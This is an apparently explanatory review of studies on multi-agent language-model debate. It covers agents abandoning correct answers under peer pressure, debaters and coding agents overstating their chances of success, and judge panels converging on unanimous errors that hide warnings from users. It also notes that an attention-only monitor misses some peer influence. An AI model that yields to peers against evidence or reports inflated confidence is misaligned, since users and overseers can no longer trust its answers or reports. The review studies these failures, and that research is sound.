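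With Qwen, the researchers also replaced the agent's reasoning with other text. Neutral filler left the gap between debate and reflection at 47 points, but reasoning about a different question cut it from 43 points to 4.6. Most of that drop came from reflection, where the share of answer changes that still showed rose from 22.3% to 48.0%. In debate, the share fell only to 52.6%. The irrelevant reasoning may simply have made the model less likely to repeat its old answer, which on a two-option question leaves only the new one.

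### What makes a message persuasive

To measure how strongly a peer's message influences an agent, Batra and colleagues divided the probability of the peer's answer by the probability of the agent's own previous answer and took the natural logarithm. The result is in logits, and an increase of 1 logit multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. If an agent assigns a probability of 80% to its own answer and 20% to the peer's, an increase of 1.4 logits makes the two equally likely.

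In Qwen, the peers' answers alone moved the decision toward the peers' answer by 0.59 logits, and their reasoning without the final answer line moved it by 1.31. Complete messages moved it by 1.95 logits, which multiplies the odds in favor of the peers' answer by seven. They moved Gemma much more, by 5.23 logits. Reasoning accounted for 69% of the sum of the two separate effects in Qwen and 60% in Gemma. The reported share for Llama, 66%, covers only values questions.

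These shares may overstate the influence of reasons, because the answer often appears in a worked solution before the final line and stays in the message when that line is deleted. The version with reasoning is also longer, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents distinguished good arguments from bad ones.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports tests of 23 models with peers who gave wrong answers. On MMLU, one wrong peer reversed 11.2% of right answers, and four unanimous peers reversed 22.8%. Adding a one-line reason made peers only 2.1 points more persuasive. Peers who claimed to be certain were less persuasive than peers who just stated the answer, on all three test sets and in at least 21 of the 23 models. Zhu and colleagues had found the opposite with four smaller models, so the effect of a confident tone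 seems to depend on the model or the wording.

Batra and colleagues also described the peer to the agent as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, and as having a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows, in logits, how far each change of description moved the decision toward the peer's answer.

| Change in the description | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
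|---|---|---|---|
| From ordinary person to professor, record unknown | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| From poor to strong record, ordinary person | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.91 |
| From no description to professor with a poor record | −0.20 | −0.99 | −0.97 |

Track record mattered more than status in all three models, though status also had a considerable effect in Gemma. This is sensible, since past accuracy on similar questions is more direct evidence than a title. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* likewise reports that agreement among peers moved models more than authority labels did. But the agents in Batra and colleagues' test could not check the track record, so a peer with a false record would have had the same influence.

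In a further test, the researchers swapped the text of the agent's previous response with that of a disagreeing peer, keeping the wording of both the same. Labeling a response as the agent's own raised its score by between 0.75 and 1.30 logits, which multiplies its odds by two to nearly four. Moving the response elsewhere in the prompt changed the decision by at most 0.03 logits.

The researchers then traced how peer messages influence the decision. In most language models, attention carries information from earlier text to later text. When the researchers blocked attention to the disagreeing peers' messages in every layer, the peers' effect disappeared in Llama and Gemma, but a fifth of it remained in Qwen. Most of Qwen's layers use a running summary of the text instead of attention, so the block doesn't apply to them. A monitor that tracked only attention would therefore miss some peer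 influence in models built this way.

### More agreement, little more accuracy

Batra and colleagues compared the majority answer after three rounds of debate with the one in the blind round. Accuracy rose from 88.0% to 89.2% with Qwen, from 77.3% to 77.8% with Llama, and by 1.2 points with Gemma. Llama's gain could be due to chance. These figures cover only questions on which every agent gave a readable answer both in the blind round and at the end. When the researchers included the other questions, debate seemed to raise accuracy by about three points, because unreadable answers counted as errors and were most common in the blind round.

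Groups were unanimously wrong more often after debate than after reflection. The rate was 9.8% of questions versus 6.6% for Qwen and 19.2% versus 11.8% for Llama, and it was 3.6 points higher after debate for Gemma. About nine in ten of Qwen's wrong group answers after debate were unanimous, so a user who double-checked only split decisions would miss most of its errors.

Debate mostly spread the answer that most agents already held. When the agents started with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, they settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. When the original majority was wrong, all three agents ended on its answer in 76% of cases after debate, for both Qwen and Llama. After reflection, they did so in 54% of cases for Qwen and 43% for Llama.

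The researchers also ran twelve rounds on 600 questions and used the correlation between the agents' errors to calculate how many independent voters the agents were equivalent to. On questions where the blind answers had differed, three debating agents were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters, while three reflecting agents were equivalent to between 1.70 and 2.10. Part of this difference comes from excluding questions on which the agents agreed from the start. After three rounds on all questions with a reference answer, the figures were 1.07 for debate in each model and between 1.27 and 1.62 for reflection.

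For many of these questions, the "right" answer is the behaviour specified in a dataset, such as refusing a request or declining to guess. Claude Opus 5 wrote another 110 questions and supplied their answers, and Batra and colleagues report no independent human check. "Wrong" unanimity can therefore mean agreement on either a factual error or a departure from the expected behaviour.

### A fact that stays readable after the answer changes

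Agents that give the same answer may differ internally. Ni and Zou tested whether an agent that joins a wrong majority still works out an intermediate fact that leads to the right answer. Their illustration asks for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is, so the model first has to identify Spain. The agent answers Madrid, three scripted peers then answer Rome, and nobody mentions Spain. If the agent switches to Rome while Spain is readable in its hidden state, the peers have changed its answer without removing the fact behind the old one.

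A lens translates a model's hidden state into words. The simplest is the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer. That step normally turns the last layer's state into a ranking of all tokens. The logit lens works poorly if earlier layers represent information differently, so the Jacobian lens first converts the earlier state, using the average effect that small changes in that layer have on the last layer.

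Ni and Zou counted a hit when the intermediate fact ranked among the lens's top 100 tokens, out of a vocabulary of at least 128,000. They subtracted the hit rate for an unrelated control, such as another country. A score of 0 means the fact was a hit no more often than the control, and a score of 1 means the fact was always a hit and the control never was. They also repeated the test with the agent's earlier answer hidden. The table shows scores for agents that gave in.

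| Model | Gave in, own answer visible | Score | Gave in, own answer hidden | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

The fact was clearly readable in three of the four models when the earlier answer was visible, and in all four when it was hidden. The logit lens scored at most 0.06 on the visible cases. Without the cut-off at 100, the logit lens also ranked the fact above the control, though only marginally in Llama, so the advantage of the Jacobian lens depends partly on that cut-off.

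Ni and Zou call these agents "silent dissenters", but say the term refers to a fact the model represents, not a belief. The hidden-answer test supports this caution. The fact was readable even when the agent couldn't see its earlier answer, so the model can work it out again from the question, which is still in the prompt. It may do so regardless of what it then answers.

A low score is equally hard to interpret. In another test, a coordinator told agents to state a particular answer regardless of what they believed. The score dropped to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to between 0 and 0.04 in the other models, although nobody had tried to persuade them. Llama's 0.03 therefore doesn't show that its peers convinced it.

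Ni and Zou tested whether the fact could still affect the answer by taking agents that had given in and pushing their hidden states toward the original fact. This brought back the first token of the original answer in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they pushed toward the unrelated control. The intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama. They picked the most effective strength for the push after seeing the results, so the successes need confirmation.

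Batra and colleagues found a similar gap between what a hidden state contains and what the model uses. They could tell from Qwen's hidden states whether the prompt had described the peer as a professor, with an AUROC of 0.85, but that description hardly affected Qwen's decisions. AUROC is the probability that a measure ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. One of the measures they built from shuffled, meaningless concept labels separated moral from factual questions with an AUROC of 0.993. Successful decoding can therefore reflect a question's topic rather than the concept the researcher set out to find.

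Votes based on hidden states were no more accurate in ordinary debates either. Ni and Zou had three copies of each model debate freely and used the lens to infer which answer each agent favoured. After the first exchange, a vote on these inferred answers was 2 to 8 points less accurate than a vote on the stated ones in all four models.

The scripted test also covers a narrow set of questions. Ni and Zou used only facts the model could recall, which were between 3% and 9% of their source collection. Agents running on three of the four models never conformed on capital cities, so those models' scores come from other kinds of question, such as which country a person's birth city is in.

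### Holding firm by seeing one's own words

Qwen3.5-4B rarely gave in to its peers when its earlier answer was in the context, but usually did when it wasn't. The questions, the peers' statements and the model's knowledge of the fact were the same in both versions, so its steadiness came mostly from having its earlier answer in the context. Batra and colleagues similarly found that text influences an agent more when it is labeled as the agent's own.

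Some reliance on an earlier answer is reasonable, because it records what the agent concluded before its peers could influence it, but this reliance would also preserve mistakes. Ni and Zou included only questions that the agent had first answered correctly, so they measured how much seeing its earlier answer helps an agent keep a correct answer, but not how much it makes an agent keep a wrong one. The effect is not universal, since Llama gave in less often when its answer was hidden.

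Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, gave Llama-3.1-8B three other models' arguments for a wrong answer. Llama yielded on 76% of questions when the arguments appeared in the user's message, and on 98% when the chat format marked them as Llama's own earlier turns. But the arguments still carried the other models' names, and presenting them as the output of a software tool had the same effect. Llama may therefore have been giving less weight to claims from a user rather than more weight to its own words.

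These percentages are based on the model's hidden states, not its written answers. Kumarappan and Mujoo ended the prompt with "The correct answer is (", which gave the model no chance to reason first, and read the hidden state at layer 25 of 32. They counted the model as yielding on a question if that state was closer to the typical state for the wrong answer than to the typical state for the right one.

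*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* reports much steadier behaviour in newer models. Committees drawn from three versions of GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling discussed 50 opinion questions. Members' final choice matched their first in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Probabilities were available only for Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. In both, the probability of the chosen option stayed close to 100% and changed by at most 3 percentage points after a peer objected.

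After an objection, Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of its own written position dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. These results are a reason not to assume that newer models are as easily swayed as the small ones. But the questions asked for opinions, so no model could be talked out of a correct answer, and the members could see their initial answers throughout. Repeating the discussions with those answers hidden would show how much of the steadiness depends on seeing them.

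### Whether preference training causes yielding

Du and colleagues suspected that their agents were agreeable because they had been trained on human feedback. This is usually done with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that people rate highly. To test this explanation, Kumarappan and Mujoo compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions. They used Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and only questions on which both versions were confident of the right answer.

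In 10 of 12 comparisons, the base model yielded at least as often as the instruction-trained one. For example, when the wrong arguments appeared as the model's own turns, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B yielded on 92% of questions and the instruction-trained version on 38%. Both exceptions involved Mistral, whose base version still yielded on 58% and 96% of questions.

Yielding therefore doesn't require preference training, and training as a whole seems to reduce it in most of these models. The comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the trained versions had also learned from example responses. RLHF could increase yielding while the examples reduce it by more. As in Zhu and colleagues' comparison, a base model may also just be continuing a pattern.

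Kumarappan and Mujoo also traced where in Llama the arguments take effect. They ran each question with and without the other models' arguments, then copied the hidden state at the point where the model answers from the run without arguments into the run with them. Copying it at layers 10 to 12 changed nothing. At layer 14 it began to restore the right answer, and from layer 18 on it recovered about 97% of the probability the right answer had lost. This suggests that the arguments influence the decision between layers 14 and 18, which is more informative than the high recovery in late layers, where little computation remains.

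The researchers infer that peer pressure suppresses the model's normal reasoning rather than switching on a special mechanism for pleasing others. They used a tool that breaks a hidden state into separate features, then reset the 100 features that the peers' arguments had changed most. This reduced the probability of the peers' wrong answer by 21.9 points. Resetting only the features that the pressure had weakened reduced it by 15.6 points, while resetting only those it had strengthened reduced it by 2.3. But resetting the 100 features raised the right answer's probability by only 3.5 points, and most of the freed probability went to other wrong answers, so the intervention disrupted the peers' influence without restoring the model's knowledge.

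Llama yielded on 36% of questions when it saw three arguments for the wrong answer with no names attached, and on 81% when the prompt added that all three agreed. When the prompt gave no arguments, only the sentence "The correct answer is X", Llama yielded on 64%, in line with the effect that Hu and Qu measured for answers without a speaker.

When one of three named models argued for the right answer instead, yielding fell from 76% to 5%. When the dissenter only stated the right answer, yielding fell to 13%. Kumarappan and Mujoo recommend building dissent into systems of several models, but they used the answer key to make the dissenter correct, and a real system would have to choose one without it. A wrong dissenter did almost no harm in their tests. When one of four models argued for the wrong answer and the other three for the right one, all marked as Llama's own turns, Llama yielded on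 0.25% of questions. But this test used only questions that Llama answered correctly and confidently on its own.

### Token probabilities and the quality of an argument

If a model assigned lower probabilities to its own words when its reasoning was poor, those probabilities could warn a user about weak arguments. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) tested this idea using debates about essay scores. One copy of GPT-4o-mini argued for a range of scores and another criticized its case. GPT-5-mini then graded each argument on how well it followed instructions, justified its claims and cited evidence. It also flagged severe failures, such as invented evidence.

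Arguments with higher token probabilities tended to get better grades, but the correlation was weak, averaging 0.34 for the agent making the case and 0.18 for the critic. Token probability also detected severe failures less well in the critic's arguments (AUROC 0.63) than in the other agent's (0.80).

Even these figures are probably too high, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarizing the probabilities and reported the strongest correlation for each set of essays. They also relied on a single model's grades and did not report whether higher token probabilities led to more accurate essay scores. A token probability measures how predictable a model's wording was to that model, not the confidence a debater states when asked.

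## How debaters rate their own chance of winning

A debater that must defend an assigned side can still become less sure of winning when it hears a strong opposing argument. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) asked debaters to estimate their chance of winning as their debates went on. On average, both sides started out overconfident and became more so.

### Three speeches and three bets

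Prasad and Nguyen ran debates on six policy motions between ten models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. In each debate, one model argued for the motion and the other against it. Each wrote an opening speech without seeing its opponent's, then a rebuttal and a closing speech. After each speech, the debater bet from 0 to 100 on its own victory. Prasad and Nguyen treat this bet as the debater's estimate, in percent, of its chance of winning.

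The experiment had four conditions of 60 debates each. In the first, different models debated each other. In the other three, each model debated a copy of itself. The second condition kept the same rules, in the third both sides were told in the prompt that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and in the fourth both sides could see the bets. The table gives the average bets in the first three conditions, where bets were private.

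| Condition | After opening | After closing | Average closing total for the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 83.3 | 166.6 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 75.2 | 150.4 |
| Copies told the odds were even | 50.0 | 57.1 | 114.2 |

The last column matters because a debate has exactly one winner. Researchers usually detect overconfidence by comparing stated confidence with results, which requires a reliable record of who was right. Here they don't need one. If side A has a true chance p of winning, side B has a chance of 100 − p. Suppose A states a and B states b. A's error is a − p, B's error is b − (100 − p), and the two errors add up to

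a + b − 100.

The zero-sum test adds the two debaters' bets on their own chance of winning. Their true chances add up to 100, so any excess over 100 is their joint overconfidence, whoever deserved to win. In debates between different models, the closing bets exceeded 100 by 66.6 points on average, so the average debater overstated its chance by 33.3 points.

The test can miss errors that offset each other. If one side of an even debate states 90 and the other 10, the total is 100 although both are wrong by 40 points. A total above 100 in a single debate doesn't prove that either side reasoned badly. Two debaters who have each found a good argument, and haven't yet heard the other's, could both reasonably say 60. But the totals should still average 100 over many debates, so in other debates both would have to find their case weak and say less than 50.

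In all 60 debates between different models, both sides ended up rating their own chance of winning above 50%, and in 61.7% of the debates both rated it above 75%. By then each side had read the other's earlier speeches, so they shared most of the evidence.

### How far to trust the bets

The debaters' bets were numbers in a model's output, and no money or reward depended on them. The payoffs that Prasad and Nguyen describe also don't make an honest probability the best bet. An ordinary even-money bet has the same problem. A debater with a 60% chance of winning gains 0.2 points on average for every point it stakes, so it should stake all 100. An experimenter could instead encourage honesty by penalizing each debater by the square of its error. A debater with a 60% chance would then get an average penalty of 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.40 for stating 100%.

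If the debaters treated the number as a stake or a show of commitment, their combined bets would not have to average 100. The condition with even odds is some evidence against this. Copies told that their chance was 50% opened at an average of 50.0, so they could use the scale as a probability. Their bets still rose by 7.1 points over the debate. However, Prasad and Nguyen found that the debaters' private reasoning sometimes did not match their bets, so the bets are an uncertain guide to what the models had concluded.

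The wording of the task may account for part of the rise. In every condition, the speech instructions included a request to explain "Why We Win", so a debater could write a case for its own victory and then estimate its chance of winning with that case in its context.

A jury of language models also picked a winner for each debate, but its verdicts were unreliable and favoured the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time. Each side's true chance of winning may therefore not have been 50%, but the debaters were still overconfident on average. If the opposition really wins 70% of debates and both sides open at 72.9%, the opposition overstates its chance by 2.9 points and the side proposing the motion by 42.9. The average is 22.9 points, the same as with even odds. The bias does make it harder to tell which debaters were overconfident, and the prompt's statement that the odds were even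 may have been false.

The paper's table combining the four conditions wrongly gives the overall opening average as 72.9, which is the average for debates between different models only. The table's rows average about 62.6, and another table in the appendix confirms this. The correct average also implies that copies with visible bets opened at about 63.5, almost the same as copies with private bets, so the debaters don't seem to have bet higher because their opponent could see.

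The error doesn't affect the zero-sum test. A more serious limit is that all 240 debates were about the same six motions, so they vary much less than a reader might expect from that many debates. The motions were also about policy. A debater defending a false answer to an arithmetic problem might lower its estimate once its opponent points out the mistake, but these debates can't show whether it would.

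Prasad and Nguyen also tried to reduce overconfidence by asking debaters to consider why they might lose. Estimates then rose by about 3 points over the debate, compared with between 7 and 11 points in the conditions in the table. The instruction is sensible and easy to add, but debaters who start well above 50 and rise by 3 points are still too confident. Any request to write about losing might also lower the next estimate, even for a debater with an excellent case. Testing this would require checking whether the request lowers the estimates of likely losers more than those of likely winners.

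### Human debaters

People also overrate their chances in debates. *A Test of Confidence Enhanced Performance*, by Meer and Van Wesep, compared American college debaters' predictions with their results. Prasad and Nguyen, who compare their models with these debaters, report that the students gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average, with a standard deviation of 35.1 percentage points.

The students' average of 65 is lower than the 72.9 of models facing different models, but almost the same as the 64.1 of models facing copies of themselves. The clearer difference is that the students' predictions were much more spread out than the models' bets. With an average of 65 on a scale from 0 to 100, the largest possible standard deviation is 47.7, which would require every prediction to be either 0 or 100. The students' standard deviation was 35.1, so many of them must have expected to lose.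 When different models debated each other, every debater's final bet was above 50.

Some of this spread may come from the setting. College teams differ in ability and often know their opponents' reputation, so they have grounds for predicting a defeat. A model that meets an unnamed opponent on an unfamiliar motion has fewer such grounds. But a debater without such information should keep its estimate near 50, and the models did this only when instructed to.

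*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) examined why people become confident in a side they didn't choose, using international debating competitions that assign sides at random. Any average difference in belief between the two sides must therefore result from the assignment and not from prior conviction. Debaters came to believe facts that favoured their side and grew more confident in its position. The effect was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of exchanging arguments and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. Van der Weele told Carnegie Mellon University that people persuade themselves "even before the debate starts".

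This resembles what the models did, but Schwardmann and colleagues asked about the facts and the merits of the position, while a debater's bet forecasts what a judge will decide. A debater can expect to win with a case it considers weak. Prasad and Nguyen collected their first estimate after the opening speech, so they can't separate the effect of preparing a case from a tendency to state high numbers about anything.

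Overconfidence may even have a benefit. Meer and Van Wesep tested a theory by Compte and Postlewaite (2004) in which confidence improves performance, so some overconfidence leaves a person better off even though it distorts their decisions. Something similar could be true of a model arguing before a judge who is swayed by confident answers, but that would be a poor reason to rely on the model's estimate of its own chance of winning.

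### Newer models and other tasks

Nobody appears to have published a replication of Prasad and Nguyen's experiment, or a version with models from 2026. In the most similar tests of newer models, the models predict their own success on programming and computer tasks, with no opponent and no side to defend.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks. The models succeeded on 35%, 22% and 27% of the tasks, and all three systematically overestimated their chances. The paper collected estimates before and after the work, including some from reviewers told to look for faults. In its opening example, a model gives a task a 72% chance of success before any code is written, and a second agent monitoring the work raises the estimate to 78%.

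*Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success on a command-line task when they had seen only its description. On one benchmark, the average estimate exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a large open model, and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

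So models give high estimates even outside a debate, and newer models still do this. The difference between GLM-5.2 and the small model suggests that stronger models may be less overconfident, but the models worked alone in both benchmarks, so the results can't show how a strong model would respond to an opponent. The results also suggest that being assigned a side doesn't explain all of the debaters' overconfidence, some of which was probably there before either model knew what it had to argue.

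Stated confidence is a poor guide to correctness in open debates too. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates among ten copies of a small model, between 78.5% and 95.6% of confidence scores were the maximum of 100, depending on the model. Copies of Ministral reported an average confidence of 98.1 on the hard arithmetic problems, but only 14.4% of their answers were right. Confidence had almost no correlation with correctness even before the copies communicated.

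Debate made agents' confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. On the harder multiple-choice questions, Qwen's agents were 4.2 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones after revising alone, but only 1.4 points more confident after debating. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) found that agents' second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with their first-round confidence but at only 0.10 with whether they were right. Answers stated with 60% to 70% confidence were right 62.9% of the time, and those stated with 90% or more were right about 58% of the time.

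### Why models cave in one setting and grow surer in the other

The agents in open debates often abandon right answers, while debaters with a fixed side become more certain of winning. These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the open-debate experiments record agents' answers and the fixed-side experiments record how likely debaters think they are to win.

Suppose an agent answers A on a two-option question and thinks A is 60% likely to be right. A peer's argument then lowers this to 30%. If the agent can change its answer, it switches to B and reports 70% confidence. Its recorded confidence rises by 10 points as it caves, even though its belief in A has halved. If the rules hold it to A and the judge is likely to share its assessment, it should report a 30% chance of winning, so the same change of mind should appear as falling confidence.

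*CRAwDAD* (2025) observed the first of these patterns in debates about cause and effect between two models, one of them Qwen3. Either model could be persuaded, and it often then became considerably more confident in its opponent's answer than it had been in its own. A model that defended its answer lost no confidence after criticism. The prompt told both models to be confident, which may partly explain this, but the results show that a model can be easy to persuade and still never report doubt.

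In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured the same thing on a larger scale, with open models from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Their agents could change answers freely and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 in each round.

| Average change or level of stated confidence | Debates that ended right | Debates that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
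| Change from first to final round | +5.5 | +10.5 |
| Change after an agent switched its answer | +10.6 | +7.4 |
| Level in the final round | 93.1 | 89.3 |

Subtracting the first row from the last suggests that debates that ended with a wrong answer began with confidence about 9 points below the others and finished only 4 points below. More than half of a difference that could have warned a user disappeared during the debate. Confidence in the wrong debates had more room to rise, and some increase is reasonable in an open debate, because several agents can all be right and a peer's agreement is evidence. These scores also had no control in which agents answered again without peers, so part of the rise may come simply from answering again.

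Still, confidence rose in these debates even though the agents had no assigned side, so an assigned side is not necessary for the rise. Assigning a side does prevent a model from changing its answer. It may also encourage the model to search only for arguments that help its case, as it seems to do with people, but no published experiment appears to have varied only the assignment while keeping the models, questions and measure of confidence the same.

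In more direct tests of instructions, telling debaters that the odds were even lowered their opening estimates of their chance of winning against a copy of themselves from 64.1% to 50.0%. Asking them why they might lose reduced the later rise in their estimates. The prompts in the two kinds of debate also differ, with one encouraging debaters to revise an answer and the other to defend it.

Instructions can change what a model expresses without changing its answer. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* studied committees that included three versions of GPT-5.6 and gave members an instruction in each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the committee, members reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies under friendly instructions and in 10% to 19% under hostile ones, but they switched their chosen option in only about one turn in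 twenty. A debater's rising win estimate could likewise come from playing the role, with little change in how it would answer the question outside the debate. This is a conjecture, because the committees discussed opinions and gave no win estimates.

A debater's own earlier text may also affect how it rates its chances. By the closing speech, its prompt contains two of its own speeches defending one side, and Batra and colleagues found that the same text moves a model more when it is labelled as the model's own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that models grew surer of an answer, and changed it less often, when they could see that they had given it. This effect was about as strong when the prompt contained the information needed to answer, which is evidence against the explanation that models give anything in the prompt more weight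 than what they have to recall from training.

The same paper found that models lose too much confidence under criticism. A single model can therefore rely too heavily on its first answer and also give too much weight to an objection. Whether it changes its answer may depend on which influence is stronger in the prompt. Ni and Zou's test with hidden answers fits this account. But these experiments measured answers or confidence in answers, and nobody seems to have hidden a debater's speeches and asked it again to estimate its chance of winning.

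One experiment could separate several of these explanations. Two models would debate questions with known answers, with their sides fixed in half the debates and free in the rest. Each debater would estimate the probability that each option is correct and its own chance of winning. A fresh copy of each model, with no side and no speeches of its own, would read the same transcript and estimate the same probabilities. If the fresh copy stayed near 50% on evenly matched debates while the debaters rose to 80%, the cause would be either the debaters' role or the presence of their own text. Labelling one side's speeches as the fresh copy's own, without asking it to defend them, would help show which.

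## Panels of model judges that see one another's verdicts

Debaters overrate their own chances of winning, so someone else has to judge the debate. The judge is often a panel of models, and similar panels grade essays, code and chatbot replies that have no answer key. The idea comes from human evaluation, which uses several raters because a single rater can be biased or inconsistent. In *ChatEval*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) also had the model judges discuss a text before voting on it.

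The main test had 80 open-ended questions, each with one reply from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, an early open model. Three people had compared the replies, and their majority verdict counted as correct. A single ChatGPT judge matched that verdict on 53.8% of the questions. Two ChatGPT judges with different roles, such as critic or member of the public, matched it on 60.0% after two turns of discussion. With GPT-4, agreement rose from 61.3% to 63.8%.

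These gains amount to five questions for ChatGPT and two for GPT-4. When both ChatGPT judges had the same role description, their score fell back to 53.8%. Longer discussions brought no clear improvement. The difference in roles may therefore have helped more than the discussion. Chan and colleagues compared the pair with a single judge, so their test doesn't show how well two judges in different roles would have scored by voting without discussion.

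### How alike the judges are before they confer

A panel is useful if its judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much mistakes differ among judges that never communicate. Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI test. They judged whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common label as the right answer.

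The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391. By the formula for effective independent voters, nine judges with that correlation are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Five are already equivalent to 1.96, so the last four add very little. Kohli repeated the measurement on three other tests.

| Test | Effective independent voters | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
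|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI (the same task with other sentences) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better reply) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The best single judge is a demanding standard, because a user needs an answer key to identify it. Kohli points out that an influential earlier study in favour of panels, by Verga and colleagues (2024), compared them with the average judge, which is easier to beat. But giving the more accurate judges more weight, which also requires the answer key, raised the panel's MNLI score only to 72.2%.

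Choosing judges from different developers helped only slightly. The average correlation was 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different ones. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini, which come from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI pairs and were wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). Nine independent judges with the same average accuracy would agree on only about 3% of pairs, and almost never on a wrong label. Some of these errors may be disputable, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the human annotators had disagreed. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators chose the same label, the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent voters.

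### Seven judges of computer code

Correlated judges still disagree on many cases, and a user can treat a split vote as a sign that the verdict needs checking. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) tracked what happened to split votes when the judges read one another's verdicts.

The cases were 600 solutions to short programming problems, written by seven models of varying ability. Seven other models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, judged each solution correct or incorrect. Shu determined the right verdict by running each solution on the problem's full set of tests. After a blind round, the judges went through three rounds of debate. In each round, every judge saw the other six judges' verdicts from the previous round and up to 400 characters of each one's reasoning, in random order and without names.

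Shu could follow 291 of the solutions through all four rounds.

| Round | Unanimous verdicts | Votes of 4 to 3 | Judges' verdicts that changed | Majority verdict right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 39.5% | 10 | – | 91.8% |
| 1 | 95.2% | 2 | 11.8% | 92.4% |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0 | 0.7% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 0 | 0.1% | 92.4% |

Nearly all of the convergence happened in the first exchange. Before the judges saw one another's verdicts, the majority was wrong on 24 solutions, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of those. After three rounds the majority was wrong on 22, an improvement that could easily be chance. All 22 of those errors were unanimous, up from 8 before the exchanges.

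Shu concludes that the debate removed a useful warning, because split votes had marked two thirds of the panel's errors. For these 291 solutions, the warning was weak. About 60% of the blind votes were split, so flagging 60% of the solutions at random would have caught nearly as many errors. Shu's counts imply that the blind majority was wrong on 9% of split votes and 7% of unanimous ones. After the debate, the panel was unanimous almost every time, and its unanimous verdicts were wrong just under 8% of the time, about as often as before.

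In the blind round on all 600 solutions, the majority was less reliable when the vote was close. It was right on 65.3% of the 98 votes that split 4 to 3, and on 85.5% of the rest. Most of the solutions with close votes are missing from the table because Shu dropped a solution as soon as any judge's response contained no readable verdict, which happened far more often on hard cases. Of the 277 solutions dropped in the first exchange, 31.1% had split the judges 4 to 3 in the blind round, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. The blind majority was right on only 70.8% of the dropped solutions.

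The experiment therefore measures how judges converge on fairly easy cases. On harder ones, debate might leave more disagreement, or it might raise or lower accuracy. One model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 failures, so Shu also recalculated the results without it. The pattern was the same, but the recalculation covered only 298 solutions, so the contested cases were still missing. A smaller test on 141 competition mathematics problems gave a similar result. Unanimity rose from 73.8% to 97.2% in one round, and unanimous errors rose from one to seven.

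### What made the judges agree

To test whether the judges converged because they found one another's arguments convincing, Shu reran the first exchange from the same blind verdicts under three other conditions. In one, each judge carefully reviewed the solution again without seeing anything from its peers. In another, it saw its peers' real verdicts without their reasons. In the last, it saw randomly invented verdicts with stock justifications that fit any solution. The table covers the 280 solutions with readable verdicts in every condition. The percentages for real verdicts alone and for full debate are calculated from the differences Shu reports.

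| What the judges saw | Unanimous verdicts | Share of debate's rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (blind round) | 43.2% | – |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| No peers, a request to look again | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Peers' real verdicts, no reasons | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Peers' verdicts and reasons | 93.9% | 100% |

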